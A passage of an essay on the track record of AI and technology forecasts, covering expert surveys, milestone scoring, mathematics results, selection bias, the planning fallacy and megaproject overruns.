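The groups now look different, but the samples are tiny. The 13% for "others" is probably one prediction out of eight. The difference also doesn't show which group was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led them into the field rather than come from what they learned there.

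The strongest surviving finding is that predictions disagreed widely, with gaps of 50 years common even among researchers. Many of the forecasters must therefore be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI first arrives. The cluster around 20 years also survives because it doesn't depend on the faulty column, although Armstrong's new table uses a wider band of 10 to 25 years. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh had again called expert judgement about AI dates poor in a 2014 follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The disagreement supports that conclusion, but there is no longer any evidence that experts do no better than laymen.

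AI Impacts later cleaned the database by removing duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, and some cases that the original researchers seemed to have collected in a biased way. With a few additions, 65 predictions remained. Those made before and after 2000 looked much ahead by similar numbers of years, but the six made before 1980 stood out. All six gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of that would be:

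0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%

The earliest public forecasters probably were unusually optimistic, but the database is a poor guide to the whole field. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The database contains only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which is far too few to show that researchers kept predicting AI was twenty years away throughout the field's history.

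### What researchers expected in 1972

A survey from 1972 gives a very different picture from the famous quotations. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question was how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results as percentages:

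| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | Miss |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | Miss |
| More than 50 years | 42% | Hit |

The results column is based on the assumption that no computer had matched an adult across the full range of mental tasks by 2022. If so, the largest group was right, though its answer was as safe as Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions. For those who expected human-level AI within 20 years, the delay ratio is at least 2.5.

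The median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, of 30 to 40 years. The poll seems to have offered only about five answers, so some people who thought 35 years likely may have chosen 50. Even so, she counted 63 answers to the question and only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI database, so if the poll and those predictions disagree, the famous optimists seem to be the unusual ones.

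People with exciting views may be more likely to make public predictions, while a survey also reaches people who would not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts compared seven later surveys with public predictions by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the public predictions, and the rest gave similar ones. AI Impacts estimated the typical difference at roughly a decade. The comparison is rough because some groups contained only a handful of people.

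Michie's poll doesn't show what researchers believed when Simon gave his talk, because by 1972 they had seen 15 years of slow progress and some had changed their minds. McCarthy had bet on a chess program in 1968, but in a letter from Stanford University (1972) he told Michie that computers more intelligent than humans might take five hundred years or only five. He thought that some fundamental discoveries were still missing and that a stroke of genius might be needed. A range that wide is unlikely to prove wrong, but it is of little use to a planner. Muehlhauser had found no record of McCarthy giving such a range before 1977, so the letter shows he was this cautious at least five years earlier.

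Some people had been cautious much earlier. In 1961 McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic about computers, and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Two years later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Most early AI papers gave no dates, so there is no way to count how many of the researchers who wrote them privately agreed with Simon.

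Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists himself. He guesses that he might well have if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours in the 1950s or 1960s, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He says he can't be sure, because he read the old arguments already knowing how the next 50 years turned out.

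## Scoring AI forecasts made since 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers about 32 milestones, and the ten-year forecasts could be checked in 2026. Donald Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists had asked about one larger, more distant goal, and it took 50 years to see who was right. The researchers surveyed in 2016, and most later panels, expected AI to take much longer to do advanced mathematics than it did. Other forecasters expected AI to change jobs and software faster than it did.

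### Thirty-two milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 invited, 352 responded. Each estimated when a few milestones would become feasible, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or winning at poker. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to.

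Some respondents said how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions should have produced the same forecasts but did not. The median respondent who gave years thought AI had a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song within ten years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%.

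Grace and colleagues combined both sets of answers and found that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. The median dates alone would put 28 in that period. For writing a good high-school essay, the median date was 2023, but the combined forecast was 2026.

### A score of 0.21

Levermore (2023) scored the median dates six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a lab could reach it within a year, so he compared AI's public achievements by February 2023 with the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that AI had reached ten.

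For the Brier score he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest of the three that the experts had dated. His published list of milestones gives these totals, with everything in the lowest group treated as 10%:

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Reached | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

(5.04 + 1.75 + 0.01) ÷ 32 = 0.21

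That is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore also tested whether the experts had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (his summary and main text differ), and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so the experts had no strong overall bias.

A harder test, which Brier used for rain, is to compare the experts with a forecast that gives every milestone the same probability. AI had reached 31% of the milestones, and giving each one a 31% chance would have scored 0.21, the same as the experts. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so the experts deserve credit for getting the total about right, but they showed little skill at picking which milestones would come first. Shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random gives an average score of about 0.27,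 and with only 32 milestones, the gap between that and 0.21 could be luck. Levermore shuffled them only once and got 0.31, which overstates the experts' advantage over chance.

The method was slightly unfair to the experts. Many of them gave a milestone a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, which implies more than 10% within five and a half. Levermore also counted only public achievements, although the question was about what a lab could do if it tried. He thought AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

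### Selected milestones ten years on

The forecast dates and the first three arrival years in the table come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the 2016 survey with a repeat in 2022. The table adds evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Milestone | 2016 median | Arrival | Delay ratio | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 1 | 2027 |
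| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 1 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | 0.5 | 2025 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2025 | 0.3 | 2027 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2026 | 0.2 | 2037 |
| Fold laundry | 2021 | Not by February 2023 | At least 1.2 | 2027 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by February 2023 | At least 1.7 | 2024 |

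The essay forecast may not be as accurate as it looks, because Levermore still marked it as unmet in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched. The two men disagreed about whether ChatGPT's essays were good enough for high marks. By the end of 2026, their disagreement affects only the delay ratio, since few people doubt that AI can write a good school essay.

Laundry is harder to settle because Levermore's short description of the task is "as well as humans" and Alexander's is "as well as the best humans". Companies have since filmed robots folding clothes, but a video doesn't show whether the robot is as fast and neat as a person, let alone the best one. The 2016 median was wrong under either description.

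Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the 2016 medians and six that came later. But his table has at least seven late ones, including five still unmet when he wrote. It also lists nine unmet milestones with a median date of 2026, including writing a hit song, assembling any Lego set and beating the best humans in a five-kilometre race. A full ten-year score would require judging whether each of those nine has been met.

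### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a six-hour math exam for undergraduates in North America. In December 2025 the median score was 2 out of 120 and the top score was 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). In 2016 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of matching the top competitors by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051.

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 on the previous year's exam, against 90 for the best human (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). Mathematicians graded the model's proofs, but the problems had been public for almost a year. The start-up Axiom avoided that weakness by getting the December 2025 problems from an official supervisor as each half of the exam began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's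 program solved all 12 problems, eight within the exam time.

A strict judge could date the milestone later, though by months at most, because eight problems are worth only 80 points, fewer than the best student scored in the same six hours. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

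DeepSeek's method helps to explain why mathematics came so early. Developers had been training models by rewarding correct final answers. That fails for proofs, because faulty reasoning can end in a correct answer and many proofs have no numerical answer to check. Shao and colleagues trained a model to mark proofs instead:

1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the team trained a *verifier* to predict these scores and list the faults.
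2. The verifier could get the score right while inventing faults, so the team trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real.
3. The team then trained a proof writer, using the verifier's scores as its reward. The proof writer also had to assess its own work, and it earned more for admitting an error than for hiding it.
4. On the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones in the light of the criticism, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed every check.

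Axiom used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This is more reliable but laborious. The proof for one problem about permutations took 518 minutes to generate and ran to 2,054 lines, although Axiom's mathematicians could sketch the same idea in a couple of paragraphs. Both systems can try many approaches because an automatic check identifies the ones that fail, whereas a robot folding shirts has no check that is as easy and reliable.

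The 2016 survey's milestone about publishable theorems was also reached decades earlier than predicted. Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics on a single day in October 2026. Levermore shortens the milestone's name to "Prove and generate top theorems", so a strict judge might require AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. Simon and Newell's theorem prediction raised the same issue.

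### Later surveys and a moving horizon

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and the new panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all before the panel's median dates. It reached eight of them before even the dates by which the panel had given them a 10% chance of being reached.

AI had already reached some of these milestones when the panel answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the panel expected a poker win in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and so took the question to mean something harder. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey. Respondents had no such reason to misread these questions, but their median forecasts still put the milestones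 four to ten years away.

Alexander suspects that respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable, whatever the year. Both panels put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50. If so, the 2016 survey was accurate partly by luck, because the medium tasks happened to arrive when predicted. A panel that always gave the same wait would have moved its dates back by the full six years between the surveys, but the median shift was three years.

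The panel's median date for the Putnam milestone in mathematics moved 24 years earlier, to 2027, which was only slightly too late. So respondents were not forecasting purely out of habit, at least where progress had been obvious.

The survey grew to 2,778 respondents in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) again asked about all 32 tasks, including any that AI had already mastered. The combined forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. But respondents still put publishable theorems 22 years away and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, 27 years away.

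### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a tested record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers.

Four questions were about either the mathematical olympiad or *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks used to measure what an AI system can do. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

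| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. However, all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one forecasting error than to four independent ones. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

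The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual total of 0.01 million. A general distrust of bold claims cannot explain both sets of errors.

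Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extrapolating the trend.

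### Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked how soon AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts, which were similar to those of superforecasters and the public.

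For comparison, mathematicians had solved one of the problems in the 25 years since the prize began, a base rate of about 4% per year. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one more solution within n years would be 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Base rate, with or without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

The experts' forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were almost the same as the base rate from a period when AI contributed nothing. Many of the panel's sceptics cited that record. They also doubted that AI could make the conceptual breakthroughs such problems require, and pointed out that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. The more optimistic panellists cited AI's recent olympiad gold medals and a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company was close to solving one of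 the problems. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave AI at least an even chance of success by 2030.

AI took about a year to solve the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved it by showing that the equations can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and said that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

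On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which sets a tight limit on how irregularly prime numbers are spread. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude and written it in about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. LEAP's question allowed substantial assistance, so a judge does not have to decide whether Alpöge or Claude deserves more credit.

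The proof came with little warning. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, though it improved a known result on a related question. Scientific American commented in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a reasonable judgement, but the proof arrived about three months later.

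The delay ratio is about 0.1 against the 27 years that researchers forecast in 2023. LEAP's question, with its 2027 deadline, was about solving a problem, so it would be wrong to record a miss because the prize had not yet been awarded. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which rules out any award before September 2028.

LEAP's members have since underestimated AI progress over a much shorter period. The research group METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In April 2026 the best model managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

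### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters closer to the industry instead overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research itself during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's own assessment from February 2026, put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A second grading in August put it at about 75%. If progress continued at those rates, the delay ratios would be 1.5 and 1.3.

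The February figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged by category to stop them from dominating. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The biggest surprise was SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark for which the scenario's forecast was 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, barely above the starting point of 72%.

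In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. In October he said the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, but it was not true of the software industry as a whole. The prediction therefore came true for a few companies but was wrong on the more natural reading, which covers the whole industry.

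The best-known forecast of this kind came from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which would be late 2026. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, which is also how Simon defended his chess prediction.

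Even the narrower claim is hard to score. In some studies AI programs have matched or beaten radiologists at finding particular problems on particular kinds of scan. But a radiologist reads many kinds of scan, compares them with the patient's history and advises other doctors. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was clearly wrong, because a hospital that followed it in 2016 would now be short of them.

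### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

In the forecasts covered so far, different people predicted AI's abilities and its effects. A survey of predictions for 2025 allows a better comparison because the same 421 people predicted both. The newsletter AI Digest recruited them around the end of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers in Grace's surveys did.

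| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
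| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two benchmark scores changed soon after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and a little too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their task was easier than the one the tournament's participants faced in 2022, because they were forecasting only one year ahead and had recent scores to extrapolate from.

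Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts combined revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, but tripling that figure would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern, which rose only slightly. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a major issue.

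### Early capabilities and late effects?

These results suggest that AI gains new abilities sooner than forecasters expect but changes the world later. Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits this pattern, as do driverless taxis, which took years to spread after the first public rides. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with one city and one set of regulations after another.

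The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of such a gap. Alpöge tried to turn the code into a proof people could read, and the attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. When Romero wrote, the day after the announcement, mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true but did not yet have an explanation they could learn from.

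The rule fails for both effects and abilities, though. Revenue, which is an effect, came early. Customers were willing to pay for AI much sooner than even enthusiasts had expected, although revenue doesn't measure how much they gained from it. The abilities to fold laundry and win at Angry Birds came late, and AI was also late to reach the *AI 2027* scenario's target for fixing software.

Some of these exceptions arise because AI has done best at work that consists of text, code or proofs, especially when a computer can check the result, and worse at handling objects. This doesn't explain the unmet game milestones, since a computer can easily keep score. But respondents to the 2016 survey were forecasting what a well-funded lab could do if it tried, and few labs had much reason to keep working on Angry Birds. Some of the game milestones may therefore have been feasible all along.

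The apparent rule may also partly reflect who made the forecasts. Broad panels of researchers and superforecasters made most of the underestimates of AI's abilities, while the forecasts from Hinton, Amodei and *AI 2027* came from enthusiasts. The survey of 421 people avoids this problem because the same people forecast benchmarks, revenue and public concern. It gives the rule little support, since they came close on most of the benchmarks, underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

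## Correcting the count for selection and bias

The people who collect predictions affect the apparent record as much as the people who make them. A hit rate covers only claims that were published, remembered and accepted for scoring, so it can be too low or too high. The claims may also be biased, because people tend to set dates for their own projects too early.

### Which claims get counted

Suppose researchers make 100 dated claims, and 40 come true on time. Years later a collector writes down the ones people still remember. If people remember 10% of the successes and are three times as likely to remember a failure, the collector finds 4 successes and 18 failures:

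4 ÷ (4 + 18) = 18%

The true hit rate is 40%. If people remember successes three times as readily as failures, as a company might when it advertises its record, the collector finds 12 successes and 6 failures, a hit rate of 67%.

Multiplying the ratio of hits to misses by the memory factor corrects the error. In the first case, 4/18 × 3 = 2/3, or 40 hits for every 60 misses. The factor is usually unknown, but a reader could estimate it by listing every dated claim in one year of an old magazine and checking which appear in the well-known collections.

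Published predictions are a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates for human-level AI are published more often, including that people prefer to say surprising things and that those who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Collectors can also miss negative predictions. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The MIRI database of AI predictions recorded Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's prediction that none would. If Kapor wins, a list like this will count Kurzweil's miss but not Kapor's hit.

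Even a careful collector can't always avoid selection bias. In an example from AI Impacts, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. All ten dates average 2050, but the five in print average 2025. The real effect seems to be smaller. AI Impacts roughly estimates it at less than a decade.

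Optimists are also more likely to become experts. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median researcher working on human-level AI expected it about two decades sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Selection could explain roughly two decades at most, because the specialists may also have known more. Adding 20 years to every specialist's date would therefore overcorrect.

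Dropping vague claims can raise or lower the hit rate. If 30 of 100 claims are too vague to score and 28 of the other 70 come true, the hit rate is 40%. It would be 28% if all the vague claims were misses and 58% if they were all hits. A judge who drops claims should publish that range.

Average delays look too short when they leave out milestones that have not arrived. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The 33 who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. That average excludes the other four, who still had not finished two semesters later. Counting each of them at 240 days, roughly two semesters, raises the average to about 75 days, which is still too low. The median is safer here because it stays the same however late the last four are.

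### Experts who called something remote

Some of the best-remembered failed predictions were too pessimistic. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in 1942 he ran one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. He and his brother flew two years later, which gives a delay ratio of 0.04.

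The philosopher Toby Ord uses these cases in *The Precipice* to argue that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we should doubt the technology but not "bet our lives against it". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had already used them to argue that nobody should expect a clear warning before human-level AI arrives. He reasoned that if Wright and Fermi did not foresee their own inventions, other people would be even more surprised.

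In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird agrees with much of what both men conclude but thinks the cases are weaker than they look. Many of his doubts come from Ord's own footnotes.

Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard so much that he set out to prove it wrong, so it was no coincidence that the discovery came the next day. Historians also disagree about when Szilard had the idea and how much of it he had worked out. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. A commenter on Aird's post replied that if dismissing a discovery can provoke someone to make it, technology is even harder to predict.

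When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so his forecast may not have been a mistake. A commenter objected that listeners hear only the word, and that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads them as badly as one who is wrong. I. I. Rabi, a physicist who was present, made a similar point at the time, saying that a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia would alarm him.

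The evidence that Wright made his prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. Aird suggests that Wright may have made up the story, misremembered it or just been expressing frustration to his brother. Even if he did make the prediction, he did not make it publicly at the time, so it is weak evidence about public forecasts.

Aird's most important objection is that someone looking for expert mistakes could find four of them whether experts were wrong 1% of the time or 99%. Even if only 1% of 10,000 dismissals were wrong, there would be 100 failures to choose from. The four cases therefore show that such errors happen, but not how often. That is enough to support Ord's warning, which requires only that a confident dismissal can be badly wrong.

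Lists drawn up in advance, such as the 2016 survey of AI researchers, give better evidence than collections of famous dismissals. The survey included its mathematical milestones before anyone knew that the experts would be wrong about them, and it also included milestones that came late, which a collection of dismissals would leave out.

The essay *Technology Forecasting* proposes a cause for this kind of pessimism. Pessimists often imagine a single route to a technology, find a difficult step on it and conclude that the whole thing will fail, although only one route has to work. If there are five independent routes and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

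1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Routes are rarely independent, so the real figure would usually be lower. But someone who had examined only one route would have estimated 10%.

### The planning fallacy

Most ten-year predictions expect things too soon. The best-tested explanation is the *planning fallacy*, in which people believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler and his colleagues tested it on students' real tasks. The times in the table are averages for finished tasks, but the last column also counts unfinished tasks as late.

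| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Delay ratio | Done by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Coursework planned for the next week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

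On average, the students were 74% sure they would finish the coursework by the dates they had predicted, twice the share who did. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest. The thesis writers also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and more than half of them finished even later.

Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Plans for doing the work made up 71% of their thoughts, their own past experience 7%, and possible problems 3%.

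The researchers then tried to correct the bias in the tutorial experiment. Reminding students how close to the deadline they usually finished made little difference. Another group also had to work out when they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual, and describe how that could happen. In that group, 60% finished on time. The average bias almost disappeared because the errors now went in both directions, but individual predictions were no more accurate. They missed by an average of 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no help.

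Sceptical outsiders can overcorrect for optimism and be no more accurate than the people doing the task. Students who read about another student's tutorial plans or past record predicted, on average, that the student would finish in 8.5 days. The students doing the tutorial predicted an average of 5.5 days and took 6.8.

These tasks took days or weeks, and everyone knew they were possible. The experiments show that people set dates too early even when they have little to gain from it, but a delay ratio of 1.8 for a student essay is weak evidence about fusion power.

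### What large projects add

Large construction projects are closer in length to ten-year predictions. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that nine out of ten projects costing a billion dollars or more go over budget. Most of its figures concern cost, but it includes a preliminary finding from Oxford University that dams took 45% longer than planned on average. At that rate, a dam planned for 10 years would take 14.5.

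Far fewer projects meet several targets at once than meet one. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author says that just under half of the projects in their data came in on budget. Only 8.5% were on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. The on-budget share is higher than Flyvbjerg's one in ten for megaprojects, probably because the data include smaller projects. A ten-year claim that names a capability, a date and a price should therefore get a lower probability than a claim about the capability alone.

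Cost overruns are uneven, which averages don't show. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and the average overrun among those is 447%. They add 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects (0.18 × 447). Average overruns also vary by project type, from 24% for highways to 85% for dams in the data summarised in ENR's *Study*.

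Some of this lateness could arise even if every planner were honest and unbiased. Suppose ten teams estimate a job that would take any of them 15 years, and their estimates range evenly from 10 to 20. If the funder chooses the fastest plan, the project will have a delay ratio of 1.5, although the average estimate was exactly right. Flyvbjerg calls a similar process "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper are often those with the most unrealistic estimates.

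### Promising more to get funded

Planners may also give dates they do not believe. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed optimism for cost overruns and delays. Flyvbjerg instead blamed "the deliberate 'cooking' of forecasts to get ventures started", and doubted that experts could go on making the same honest mistake for decades. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that experts do not reliably learn from mistakes. The student experiments support that reply, since the students said about two thirds of their earlier projects had finished late and still chose early dates.

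Kahneman interviewed planners of large infrastructure projects around New York, and Flyvbjerg (2021) reports in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that he and Kahneman later agreed that optimism and deliberate distortion are both causes. Optimism dominates when little is at stake, and deliberate distortion becomes more important as the money and political pressure increase.

Most of the direct evidence for distortion comes from admissions. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that when he asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, the engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The owner of the Channel tunnel told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, and the overrun was 80%. Outsiders can't tell whether that was deception or optimism, because they couldn't see what the company's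 managers privately expected.

This research is about railways and tunnels, but scientists who seek grants face a similar temptation to overpromise. Markram's 2013 promise was about a project with a large European grant, but he had made much the same promise in 2009, which suggests that he believed it. To tell whether a forecaster believes a prediction or is using it to sell a project, a reader would need the forecaster's private estimate or a bet at the same odds.

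### Scaling up from one working part

Forecasters with a working prototype may assume that the remaining work needs no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala criticised AI forecasters for not showing that existing ideas were enough, but thought predictions about copying a brain from scans were among the few exceptions. That judgment now looks generous, because it is still unclear which biological details a copy needs.

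No experiment isolates this cause the way Buehler and his colleagues isolated the planning fallacy, so the evidence comes from individual cases, such as Blue Brain's rat column and IBM's early simulations.

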